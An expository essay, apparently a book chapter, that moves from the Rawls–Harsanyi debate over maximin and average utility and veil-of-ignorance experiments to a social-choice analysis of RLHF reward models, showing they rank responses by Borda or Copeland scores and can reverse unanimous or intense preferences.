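Harsanyi first tested maximin against everyday risks. Suppose you live in New York and can choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that you would have to fly to. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires you to stay, however safe the flight and however good the job. By the same reasoning, you could never cross a street. Rawls agreed in 2001 that maximin would be irrational as a general rule for choices under uncertainty, but wrote that he had never proposed it as one. By then he called it a useful heuristic for the parties and no longer thought his argument depended on it.

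Harsanyi next objected to the difference principle itself. He imagined a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi thought the difference principle would require giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although it would do the other patient far more good. He also imagined a treatment that would very slightly help one severely disabled person, but whose cost would deprive many gifted students of higher education. The difference principle would require the treatment, however many students lost out.

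Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin was "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic structure of society, not for doctors and their patients. Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept". A health service must decide whether to favour the patients who would benefit most or the most hopelessly ill, and its decision may affect hundreds of thousands of people. He asked how many people a choice had to involve before the basic principles of morality changed.

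Harsanyi was right that size alone can't make the difference, but Rawls has a better defence than the one Harsanyi attacked. The difference principle ranks people by their lifelong prospects for primary goods such as income, and Rawls assumed citizens able to cooperate fully in society over a complete life. A terminal illness or a severe disability falls outside that assumption. Harsanyi's example of the patients therefore doesn't count against the principle, but Rawls is left with no answer to who should get the drug.

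Harsanyi also argued that nobody can avoid assigning probabilities, at least implicitly. Suppose someone offers you either $100 if a certain candidate wins an election or $100 if the candidate loses. Refusing both would be foolish, and your choice shows which result you consider at least as likely as the other. Similarly, he argued, someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly so, and nothing justifies that belief. He thought equal probabilities can express the moral idea that everyone's interests deserve the same initial weight.

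Rawls never refuted this argument. He ruled out purely subjective probabilities by stipulation, said the topic raised difficult questions he wanted to avoid, and gave the lack of known probabilities only a minor role in his later case. The election example is also easier than the original position because losing the bet has no penalty, so it doesn't settle whether a trustee may risk someone else's liberties on a guess.

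In the postscript, Harsanyi accepted part of Rawls's argument about information. Maximin depends less on detailed comparisons of people's utilities, so he thought it was a convenient approximation for questions such as how to tax incomes. If a maximin study recommended a top tax rate of 50%, a utilitarian could infer that the right rate was probably a little lower. But he held that a basic moral principle has to be exactly right.

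### Can people live with what they agreed to?

Harsanyi's 1975 paper does not discuss what Rawls called the strains of commitment. The parties in the original position make a binding agreement, and Rawls argues that people can sincerely agree to fewer things than they can rationally choose. A gambler who loses can try to recover the money, but someone who agrees to average utility has promised to accept the result for life and to regard it as just, even if it restricts their religion. If the parties doubt that the people they represent could keep such a promise, they can't make it in good faith.

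This argument doesn't assume that the worst outcome is likely, so Harsanyi's point about probabilities doesn't defeat it. But it does assume that maximizing average utility sometimes requires intolerable sacrifices. Harsanyi removes some of these cases by excluding malicious preferences. Rawls asked what entitles a utilitarian to give certain satisfactions no weight, and whether the exclusion relied on an unstated theory of rights. Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill only partly answers these questions.

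Utilitarians can also answer the argument by guaranteeing a minimum. In 2001 Rawls considered a rival he called restricted utility, which kept his equal liberties and fair opportunities but replaced the difference principle with average utility above a social minimum. He thought it was probably the strongest utilitarian alternative. With a minimum of 11, restricted utility favors the third economic system in the table above, where the groups get 12 and 30, while the difference principle favors the second, where they get 14 and 20.

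Since this rival already excludes the worst outcomes, Rawls set the rule of prudence aside and gave other reasons for preferring the difference principle. He argued that citizens would argue endlessly about what maximizes average utility, because no reliable public measure of utility exists. He also argued that if the minimum covers only the essentials of a decent life, the poorest may not rebel, but they may withdraw and become cynical about a society whose principles don't seem to be theirs. Under the difference principle, they can see that others' greater advantages also work for their good.

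Rawls also argued that restricted utility requires a bigger sacrifice from the poorer group than the difference principle requires from the richer one. This looks wrong in units of income, since under the difference principle the better-off give up 10 so that the others can have 2 more. His claim makes sense only if a sacrifice is harder to justify to someone who already has less. That is his idea of reciprocity, which a utilitarian need not accept. Rawls himself called the result of this comparison less clear and decisive than his case against average utility without a guarantee.

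Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that people often mistake the disagreement for a technical one about decision theory. On his account, Rawls's model expresses autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality, while Harsanyi's expresses impersonality. The later exchanges support this reading, because even after Rawls stopped claiming that the rule of prudence holds in general, the two still disagreed about whether a large enough gain to some people can justify a loss to someone who already has less.

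### What each rule must compare

Average utility and maximin also require different kinds of comparisons between people's utilities. In the 1970s, Amartya Sen, and Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, classified rules by the comparisons they require. We can test what a rule requires by rescaling people's utilities and checking whether the rule still selects the same option. The table does this for Ann and Bob.

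| Measurement | Even (Ann, Bob) | Uneven (Ann, Bob) | Higher average | Better for the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 9, 9 | 0, 25 | Uneven | Even |
| Ann's numbers all raised by 30 | 39, 9 | 30, 25 | Uneven | Uneven |
| Square root of every number | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | Even | Even |

Raising all of Ann's numbers by 30 doesn't change how much she loses when we move from Even to Uneven, so average utility still favors the same arrangement. To apply it, we need units that let us compare one person's gains with another's losses, but we don't need to know who is better off. Maximin now favors a different arrangement, because Bob has become the worst-off person under both.

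Taking square roots keeps everyone in the same order but shrinks large gains more than small ones. Maximin's choice stays the same because it depends only on comparisons of utility levels, meaning who is better off than whom, but average utility now ranks Even first. In general, average utility gives the same ranking if we replace each Uᵢ with aᵢ + bUᵢ, where b is positive and the same for everyone. Maximin gives the same ranking if we apply the same increasing function to everyone's utility.

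Both rules require comparisons between people, which many economists distrusted. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare*, quotes Kenneth Arrow's 1951 remark that it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. Maximin doesn't add utilities, but it still requires identifying the worst-off person. Rawls proposed comparing primary goods, such as income and legal rights, because they are easier to observe than satisfaction. But two people with equal incomes may differ greatly in what they can do with them.

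Both rules in the table are what Sen called welfarist, because they judge a situation only by the personal welfare it produces. Rawls's full theory also uses other information. Its first principle protects liberties directly, so knowing everyone's utility would not be enough to apply it.

### What people choose behind experimental veils

Several researchers have tested what people choose behind an artificial veil of ignorance. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had groups of five discuss and try to agree on a rule for distributing income before each member was randomly assigned an income class, which determined their pay. The groups could maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, or maximise the average subject to either a floor or a limit on inequality. Hardly any chose to maximise the lowest income. Most chose the average with a floor, which is close to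 the restricted utility that Rawls considered the strongest rival to his own principles.

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, found that people made more utilitarian choices after reasoning behind a veil of ignorance. Their studies used a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical one, a policy for self-driving cars and a real charitable donation. In the donation study, participants decided whether $200 should go to a charity that would cure one American of blindness or one that would cure two people in India. The researchers first asked some participants to imagine a one-in-three chance of being the American and a two-in-three chance of being one of the Indians (Marketplace, *Want to be fair?*, 2020). These participants were more likely to choose the charity that would cure the two people in India.

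In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman take such results to support consequentialism, the view that consequences alone make acts right or wrong. But the donation study can't distinguish Harsanyi's principle from Rawls's. Someone stays blind whichever charity gets the money, so the worst-off person fares equally badly and maximin ranks the two donations equally. The refined version of maximin, which breaks ties by comparing the next-worst-off, ranks curing two people higher, as average utility does. The study shows that a veil makes people less partial to their compatriots, as both philosophers would have predicted.

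In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) had people choose between the two standards. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed data from 2,101 of them. Participants believed they were harvesting trees with three other people, but the others were bots. The four fields ranged from sparse to dense, and participants were promised a larger bonus for a larger harvest. Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant, which would either help the most disadvantaged players or maximise the total harvest by helping those with the best fields. Participants in one condition chose behind a veil, before learning which field was theirs, while those in the other already knew.

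In the second study, with 890 recruits, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. The ratio was 9.3 in the smaller first study, with a wide margin of error, and 2.2 in the third, where people played the game in real time. It was 4.5 in the fourth, although the researchers told participants that the other players were bots. In the fifth study, they replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no significant effect. The wording evidently matters, and the phrase "the players who are most disadvantaged" may itself have encouraged people to help them.

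The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. Some of those who had chosen to help the worst-off would now do better under the other principle. Among these participants in the second study, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Of the people who had chosen the largest harvest behind the veil, only 29% kept their choice when they would do worse under it.

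The team also tested whether people were simply avoiding risk, as Harsanyi's reading of Rawls suggests. In the first study, attitudes to risk explained 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness in participants' explanations explained 51.2%. The second figure probably overstates the role of fairness, because participants gave their reasons after choosing, and "fairness" is a natural word for a decision to help the disadvantaged. An experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch, which Weidinger and colleagues cite, offers cleaner evidence. People behind a veil gave the worst-off more priority when their choice affected others than when it affected only themselves, a difference that caution about their own prospects can't explain.

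These experiments probably disagree in large part because they gave participants different options. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups could combine a floor with a high average, and most did. Weidinger's participants had only two principles to choose from, and the one that produced the larger harvest gave more to people who already had more. Huang's participants could help more people without making the worst-off any worse off. The stakes and the odds also varied. The tree harvest paid a bonus of at most £1.50, while the donation study specified the odds of going blind.

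None of the experiments reproduces Rawls's veil, because random assignment among a few known positions lets people treat each as equally likely, as Harsanyi assumed. Many participants still gave priority to the worst-off. The participants in Weidinger's studies all lived in the United Kingdom, and the researchers told PsyPost (*DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, 2023) that they would like to see the results tested in other regions and other uses of AI. Such experiments can show which principles people find acceptable when they can't favour themselves, but not that Rawls's trustees would choose the same way, since a trustee deciding on someone's liberties for life has more reason for caution than a player with a small bonus at stake.

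## What voting rule does a pooled reward model apply?

To follow Harsanyi, developers would need people's gains and losses on a common scale, and to follow Rawls they would need to know who is worst off. Pooled data contain neither, because they record only which responses won which comparisons. Given enough data, a reward model fitted to these comparisons ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is its average probability of beating the alternatives it may be compared with. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed ranking election candidates this way in eighteenth-century France.

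*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the Borda count with five people's favourite colours. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. A colour earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another colour. Red earns 5 points against green and 2 against blue, for a total of 7. Blue earns 3 against each of the others, for a total of 6, and green earns 2. Red wins, even though three of the five voters put blue first. Dividing each total by the maximum possible 10 points gives Borda scores of 0.7 for red, 0.6 for blue and 0.2 for green.

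### Why fitting ranks by Borda score

Suppose a single prompt has a fixed list of possible responses, raters compare every pair equally often, and we know the true win probability for each pair, as we would after unlimited comparisons. If each response's score can be set freely, fitting the reward model means choosing the scores that minimise the average logistic loss.

Consider what happens to the loss if we raise the score of response A slightly and leave the others alone. For a single pair, A against B, calculus gives the slope of the loss as

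σ(r(A) − r(B)) − P(A preferred to B),

which is the predicted win probability minus the observed one. If the model predicts too few wins for A, the slope is negative, and raising A's score reduces the loss. At the minimum, the slopes for all of A's opponents must cancel out, so

average over B of σ(r(A) − r(B)) = average over B of P(A preferred to B).

The right-hand side is A's Borda score. The fitted model may mispredict win rates for individual pairs, but each response's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate.

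We still have to show that a higher Borda score means a higher fitted score. Let f(t) be the average predicted win rate of a response with score t against every response on the list, counting a comparison with itself as a tie. The tie adds the same amount to every response's total, so it doesn't affect the order. The function f is the same for every response, and it rises with t because the logistic function does. Each response's Borda score, with the tie included, equals f of its fitted score, so both scores rank the responses in the same order.

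Fitting the colour votes gives red a score of 1.55, blue 1.24 and green 0.

| Pair | Voters who prefer the first colour | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red or blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red or green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue or green | 60% | 78% |

Red's win rates average 70% in both columns, and the averages for blue and green match too. But the model predicts that most people prefer red to blue, when most prefer blue. No three scores could reproduce all three votes, so the fit gets every pair somewhat wrong. Training a policy on these scores magnifies the reversal. If the three colours start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the policy answers "red" about 95% of the time. If they start out unequal, training still multiplies the probabilities of answers with higher Borda scores by larger factors, as Halpern and colleagues show, but the top-scoring answer can stay rare if the starting model hardly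 ever gave it.

Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of averages to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did others later, but all of them assumed that the votes came from a Bradley–Terry model. Under that assumption the result is harmless, because the response with the higher score also wins the majority vote. Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues brought it to RLHF, where raters may disagree for lasting reasons. Their version adds a small penalty on large scores. Without it, a response that won every comparison would have no best score, because a higher score would always fit better.

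### Who picks the alternatives

In practice, raters don't see every pair equally often, because developers usually sample the candidate responses from a language model, which produces some kinds of answer far more often than others. If they draw both candidates from the same mix, the theorem still holds, but a response's Borda score becomes its probability of beating a candidate drawn from that mix. Collecting more data won't remove this dependence, because the mix is part of the score's definition.

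Suppose a share g of the sampled colours are green. Against a green candidate, red wins 100% of the votes and blue only 60%. Against a red or a blue candidate, blue does better than red by 10 percentage points, if we count a colour's meeting with itself as a tie. Red's Borda score therefore exceeds blue's by

0.4 × g − 0.1 × (1 − g),

which is positive when g is above 20%. So red wins if more than a fifth of the candidates are green, and blue wins if fewer are, although no voter's preferences differ between the two cases.

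Near-duplicates can change the result in the same way. If a model produces nine candidate answers, four naming red, four blue and one green, then green's share is 11% and blue wins. If the model adds two paraphrases of the green answer, green's share rises to 27% and red wins. Language models often produce paraphrases, which are harder for developers to merge than exact copies.

Voting theorists call such near-duplicates clones. A method is robust to clones if a near-copy of a response gets almost the same score as the original and hardly affects the other scores. Halpern and colleagues report that Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved in 2025 that standard fitting lacks this robustness, and proposed weighting each candidate by the proportion of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Three green paraphrases then roughly share the weight that one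 would have had. The winner no longer depends on the number of paraphrases, but it does depend on the measure of distance, which someone has to choose. Red wins if green answers fill a third of the space under that measure, and blue wins if they fill a tenth.

Developers can influence a pooled reward model without rating any responses themselves, by choosing the model that writes the candidate responses. In politics, whoever sets the agenda can often influence a vote in a similar way, without casting one.

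The theorem also requires the two candidates in each comparison to be drawn independently. If some pairs are compared more often than independent draws would produce, each response's average prediction still matches its average result, but the averages for different responses cover different opponents. A response compared mostly with weak ones could then have a high win rate and a modest score.

### A majority vote on each pair

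Some developers collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the dissent as noise. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model fitted to these majority choices instead ranks responses by Copeland's rule, which counts how many other responses each one beats in a majority vote.

Majority labelling turns every win probability above one half into 1 and every one below it into 0, so a response's average win probability becomes the proportion of majority contests it wins. By the earlier proof, the model then ranks responses by that proportion, which is Copeland's rule. Among the colours, blue beats both of the others and red beats only green, so blue comes first. Copeland's rule ignores the size of a majority, so blue's 3–2 win over red counts as much as red's 5–0 win over green. Majority labelling decides which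 colour wins here, even though an engineer might regard it as routine data cleaning.

### Tests of equal treatment

Social choice theorists study how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, usually by testing voting rules against axioms, which are properties that a good rule arguably should have. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes these axioms as an "audit vocabulary" for learned systems. The table gives the results for both rules when every response has its own free score.

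| Test | What it requires | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Swapping two raters' complete sets of votes changes nothing | Passes | Passes |
| Neutrality | Swapping two responses in every vote swaps them in the result | Passes | Passes |
| Unanimity | If everyone prefers A to B, A ranks above B | Passes | Passes |
| Majority consistency | A response that more than half of raters rank first comes first | Fails | Passes |
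| Condorcet consistency | A response that beats each of the others in a majority vote comes first | Fails | Passes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | How A ranks against B depends only on how each rater ranks those two | Fails | Fails |

A voting rule can satisfy **anonymity** and still let some people cast more votes than others. Suppose the five voters compare only red and blue, and blue wins 3–2. If each of red's two supporters judges the pair twice, red wins 4–3. The rule is still anonymous, because swapping the names on the votes doesn't change the result. Developers could correct for this by dividing the weight of each judgment by the number of judgments its rater made, but pooled data don't show which rater made each judgment.

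The fitting step satisfies **neutrality**, but the whole procedure hardly does. The kinds of response the sampling model writes most often have the most influence on everyone's Borda scores, and training starts from a policy that is already more likely to produce some responses than others.

Borda scores satisfy unanimity, meaning that if every rater prefers A to B, A scores higher than B. Each rater who prefers A to B also prefers A to everything they rank below B, so A does at least as well as B against every other option and wins every vote against B itself. This assumes that each rater's preferences are consistent.

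**Majority and Condorcet consistency** both fail in the colour example, where blue is the first choice of three voters in five and beats each of the other colours head to head. A response that beats all others in this way is called a Condorcet winner, and one does not always exist. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, Ana ranks red above blue above green, Bob ranks green above red above blue, and Carla ranks blue above green above red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. The three colours in this Condorcet cycle have equal Borda scores. Chance variation in training would probably give one of them a slightly higher score, and the policy would then favour it for no good reason.

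Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that no reward model can represent such a cycle. A win probability of two thirds corresponds to a gap of 0.69 between scores, so the three gaps from red to blue to green and back to red would have to add up to 2.08. But they must add up to zero, because the cycle ends at the score where it started.

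**Independence of irrelevant alternatives** fails because Borda scores depend on the whole list. Blue beats red when they are the only colours, but red beats blue once green is added, even though nobody's preference between red and blue has changed. Voters can take advantage of this. If the three who like blue best pretend to prefer green to red, blue keeps its 6 points, green gets 5 and red drops to 4, so blue wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. A lone rater who sees only a few pairs and doesn't know how others vote would find this difficult, but an organised group might manage it.

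### Arrow's theorem

Voting rules other than Borda also violate independence. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a single group ranking. If such a rule satisfies unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, it is a dictatorship, meaning that one voter's every preference becomes the group's, whatever the others want.

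A dictatorship violates anonymity, so a rule that treats raters alike must violate some other condition. Borda and Copeland both violate independence, so it would be unfair to criticise reward models in particular for violating it. Their failure to choose the majority's favourite is a fairer criticism, because Copeland's rule chooses that favourite while treating raters alike.

Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that take rankings as input. It does not cover average utility and maximin because they also use comparisons between people. A rule is also not covered by the theorem if it returns a lottery over responses instead of a ranking, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend for training.

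### When everyone agrees and the reward model doesn't

The proof that Borda respects unanimity assumes that each response's score can be set independently, but real reward models compute all their scores from shared parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which each response is described by a fixed list of numbers, called features, its score is a weighted sum of them, and fitting adjusts only the weights. The paper proves that the fitted model can then score B above A even if every rater prefers A.

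A version of their example, with invented labels for the features, starts with three responses.

| Response | Warmth | Detail | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusive | 2 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Friendly | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Curt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sixty per cent of the raters like warmth and care even more about detail, so they rank the responses in the order listed. The other 40% dislike warmth and don't care about detail, so they rank them in reverse. Every pair has the same 60–40 split, so the best fit spaces the three scores evenly. Warmth also rises in even steps, so the fit gives warmth a weight of 0.27 and detail a weight of zero.

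Both groups would prefer a response that is slightly colder and slightly more detailed than the curt one, the majority for its detail and the minority for its coldness. But the model rewards only warmth, so it scores this response lower than the curt one.

Adding this response to the training data doesn't solve the problem. In the full example, each of the three responses has a near-copy, and raters compare all six. But the curt response and its copy barely differ, so scoring them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss. The comparisons that raters dispute are between very different responses, and these determine the weights. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare the effect to a limited budget. Disagreement among raters penalises large weights, so the total weight is limited, and the fit allocates it to comparisons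 that are common or whose responses are far apart.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that replacing weighted sums with a more flexible model is not enough to guarantee unanimity. They construct cases with only three voters in which unanimity fails for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. They conjecture that it also fails for deeper networks, including transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

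Large groups of raters rarely agree completely, but Hollender and Kraiczy also apply the result to training in which written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, take the place of voters. A failure of unanimity there means that a response can be worse than another by every principle and still score higher.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured how often such reversals happen with real preferences. Their data came from an experiment on group deliberation, in which each member of a five-person group ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 groups at a time and fitted a weighted sum of 768 features to the rankings. Bradley–Terry fitting reversed 2.24% of the preferences that all five people shared and 22.71% of those that only a majority shared. The first figure is low but not negligible,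 because nobody in the group wanted those reversals. The second is due partly to the voting rule and partly to the weighted sum, which can't produce every ranking.

### Can developers restore the axioms?

The three teams propose different remedies. Ge and colleagues build a ranking from the top down. For each place, they consider the responses that a weighted sum can put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and choose the one with the highest Copeland score. This satisfies unanimity and majority consistency, but it assumes that a weighted sum could reproduce every rater's ranking. If no weighted sum respects all the unanimous preferences, the method can't fill even the first place.

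Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption. They let each response's score depart slightly from the weighted sum, and they minimize the total departure, or slack, needed for the scores to respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. They also add a penalty for each comparison the weights alone get wrong, because slack doesn't help with new responses and they later discard it, keeping only the weights. On the deliberation data, this reduced reversals to 0.44% of unanimous preferences and 1.72% of majority ones. They report these rates for the rankings they fitted, so the improvement might be smaller on responses the model has not seen.

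Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the data. A comparison can be pictured as an arrow from one response's features to the other's. They prove that a weighted sum respects unanimity if the arrows point equally in all directions and have the same length, provided that at least two voters differ. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but spreading the directions evenly is much harder with hundreds of features and might require new comparisons. Even then, the fitted weights can contradict the majority on some pairs, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a defect. If voters form two camps, following the majority on every pair means switching entirely from one camp's view to the other's when the second camp's share passes 50%, and a gradual shift may be preferable.

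More detailed features can also add error. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's error into two parts. One comes from features too coarse to distinguish responses that people judge differently, and it shrinks as the features become more detailed. The other comes from cycles in majority preferences, and it tends to grow, because a model that distinguishes more responses has to fit more inconsistent majorities. In their experiments on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

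Most of this work treats the features as fixed, but developers often train them together with the final score. Nobody in this literature has shown how often a full-scale reward model reverses a preference that everyone shares. The theorems establish that such reversals can happen, and the deliberation data suggest that they occur with simple models at a rate of a few per cent.

### The case for Borda

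Supporters of the Borda rule see it as an advantage that the majority's favourite can lose. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. Red is everyone's first or second choice, whereas blue is the last choice of two voters in five. If we vary the size of the two groups but keep their rankings, blue wins only when its supporters make up more than two thirds of the voters. A minority of more than a third can therefore block the outcome it likes least, which it could not do under majority rule.

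The classic criticism of such a rule is that it rewards blandness. A distinctive reply that many people love and many dislike can lose to one that nearly everyone finds passable. Whether that is a fault depends on the reply's purpose, since most people would accept a bland answer to a medical question more readily than a bland poem.

But Borda doesn't reliably find compromises either. Suppose the panicking presenter could also get a reply that mixes warmth with blunt advice. Sixty raters in a hundred rank the warm reply first, the mixed one second and the blunt one last, and the other forty rank them in the opposite order. Averaged over its two opponents, the warm reply has a Borda score of 0.6, the mixed one 0.5 and the blunt one 0.4. The warm reply wins, so forty people get the reply they like least, although nobody ranked the mixed one last. Changing the proportions of the three candidates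 would not put the mixed reply first. Red won the colour vote because the minority ranked it first, but everyone ranks the mixed reply second.

In a different defence, Xiao and colleagues argue that a reward model does choose the majority winner when exactly one rater judges each pair of responses. This setup is common because a second judgment would double the cost. With one judgment per pair, every observed win rate is either 0 or 1, so Borda and Copeland give the same ranking. If the data contain a Condorcet winner, the fitted reward model ranks it first.

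The proof is sound, but its "majority" is the single judgment collected for each pair, which may differ from what most people prefer. Suppose we ask one randomly chosen voter about each pair of colours. Blue, the real majority favourite, wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), while Red wins both of its own 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the three judgments form a cycle and the fit gives all three colours the same score. If a single rater ranks all the responses to a prompt, as InstructGPT's raters did, that rater's ranking counts as the majority for that prompt.

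A reward model also learns from many similar prompts. One judgment on each of a thousand similar questions probably has much the same effect as a thousand votes on one question, which would move the fitted model back towards the Borda count. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority rule "largely incidental", a by-product of limited budgets, and recommend that developers who can afford several judgments per pair take the majority vote on each.

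The choice between the rules makes no difference in two other situations. One is when a prompt has only two possible responses, since a Borda count between two options is a majority vote. The other is when the Bradley–Terry model is true, meaning that a single set of scores accounts for all the win probabilities. No set of scores can do this in the colour vote.

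## Does a pooled reward model maximise average utility?

Pooling and Harsanyi's thought experiment both involve a fair lottery over people. In pooling, the person drawn decides which response everyone gets, whereas in Harsanyi's thought experiment you will live that person's life, so you care how much each response would help or hurt you in it.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, pooling has the same effect on each person's expected welfare as a lottery that draws a rater at random for every query and gives the response that rater picks. They assume that utilities are weighted sums of known features, that users ask the same mix of questions the raters judged, and that the language model gives each response as often as the fitted scores predict. Training with a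 small β breaks the last assumption, because the model then gives the responses most raters prefer more often than the scores predict.

To compare the two lotteries, suppose each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities, uᵢ. The lotteries then judge response A against response B by these averages:

- Lottery over deciders: the average of σ(uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B))
- Lottery over lives: the average of uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B)

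The two averages differ only in the logistic function σ. It is nearly a straight line for small gaps, so the two averages mostly agree there. For large gaps it flattens out, so a rater who cares enormously adds hardly more to the first average than one who cares a good deal.

### Mild gains for many, heavy losses for a few

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a hypothetical population in which 70% of people gain 1 unit of utility from an option, compared with going without it, and the other 30% lose 4 units.

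| Group | Share | Utility from the option | Chance of choosing it | Adds to win probability | Adds to average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild supporters | 70% | +1 | 73.1% | 51.2 points | +0.7 |
| Strong opponents | 30% | −4 | 1.8% | 0.5 points | −1.2 |
| Everyone | 100% | | | 51.7% | −0.5 |

The option wins 51.7% of the comparisons, so the fitted reward model scores it 0.07 above the alternative. Harsanyi's observer would reject it because it lowers average utility by half a unit. If the opponents lost 4,000 units instead of 4, the option's win probability would fall only to 51.2%, because opponents who already reject it 98 times in 100 can hardly reject it more often.

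The result depends on how decisively people choose. If everyone's stakes were a tenth as large, supporters would choose the option 52.5% of the time and opponents 40.1%. The option would win only 48.8% of comparisons, so pooling would agree with the observer. The ratio of gains to losses is the same, but the smaller gaps fall on the straight part of the curve. When raters are hesitant, their choice rates partly reflect how strongly they feel, but this information is lost when they choose decisively.

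The Pell Grant example has the same structure. Harsanyi's observer left the grant out when each poorer student stood to lose 3 units by not hearing about it, but mentioned it when the loss was 10. If the students choose by the Bradley–Terry model, leaving it out wins 59.4% of comparisons in the first case and 58.5% in the second, so more than tripling the loss lowers that share by less than a percentage point.

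### Summaries of three lengths

With only two options, a pooled reward model follows the majority, so it can override a minority with stronger preferences. With three options, it can also choose one that hardly anyone feels strongly about. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader, whose utilities for summaries of different lengths are as follows.

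| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who love long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Readers who love short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Readers who mildly prefer medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda score, if readers waver | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| Borda score, if readers always pick what they like better | 41.7% | 66.7% | 41.7% |

The short and long summaries tie for the highest average utility, and the medium one has the lowest. A pooled reward model nevertheless ranks the medium one first. If readers choose by the Bradley–Terry model, its lead is tiny, because readers who love an extreme very consistently choose it over the medium summary, while readers who prefer the medium summary often choose the other one. If all readers pick the summary they like better, the medium one wins two thirds of its comparisons. It beats the short summary because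 the two types of reader who each gain 1 unit of utility from it outvote the one type who loses 3.

Shirali and colleagues tested a similar population by relabelling a public dataset of chatbot conversations as if three types of user had judged them, preferring long, medium-length and short exchanges respectively. A reward model trained the usual way on the pooled labels agreed with the types' average utility on 89.6% of test pairs. A model trained by a method designed to recover the average, which needs labels from every type, agreed on 93.9%. Ordinary difficulties in learning therefore probably caused most of the first model's errors, with disagreement between the types adding about four percentage points.

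They also looked for the effect in opinion data. In a Pew Research Center survey, 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, on a scale from A (very likely) to D (not at all likely). The researchers split respondents into Republicans, Democrats and people with no stated leaning, and estimated each group's utility for each answer from how often the group gave it. C has the highest Borda score, although it is the second or third choice of each group. D has the highest average utility and is the first choice of Republicans and the second choice of people with no leaning.

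This case is more useful as an illustration of the arithmetic than as a measure of welfare. "Not at all likely" is a respondent's prediction about their own shopping, and it is unclear what giving that answer to everyone would mean. The survey does show that real patterns of disagreement can make the two rules give different results. Unlike average utility, Borda rankings can also change when developers change the mix of alternatives. Some change in the mix could alter the ranking for 306 of 1,519 Pew questions, and in 136 of those the top answer changed.

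### How strong preferences lose weight

Two results describe how pooling changes utilities. The first applies to raters who always choose the response they like more. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score is then an average of percentiles. Pooling replaces each person's utility for a response with the share of alternatives that person likes less, counting ties as half, and averages these shares. If a reader's utilities for short, medium and long summaries are 0, 1 and 4, they become 0, ½ and 1. The step from medium to long was worth three times as much as the step from short to medium, but the two steps now count the same.

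If there are many alternatives and a person's utilities for them follow a bell curve, most responses fall near the middle. A small improvement there raises a response's percentile a lot, while a large improvement near either end raises it only a little. Pooling therefore exaggerates differences between ordinary responses and shrinks the difference between a bad response and a disastrous one.

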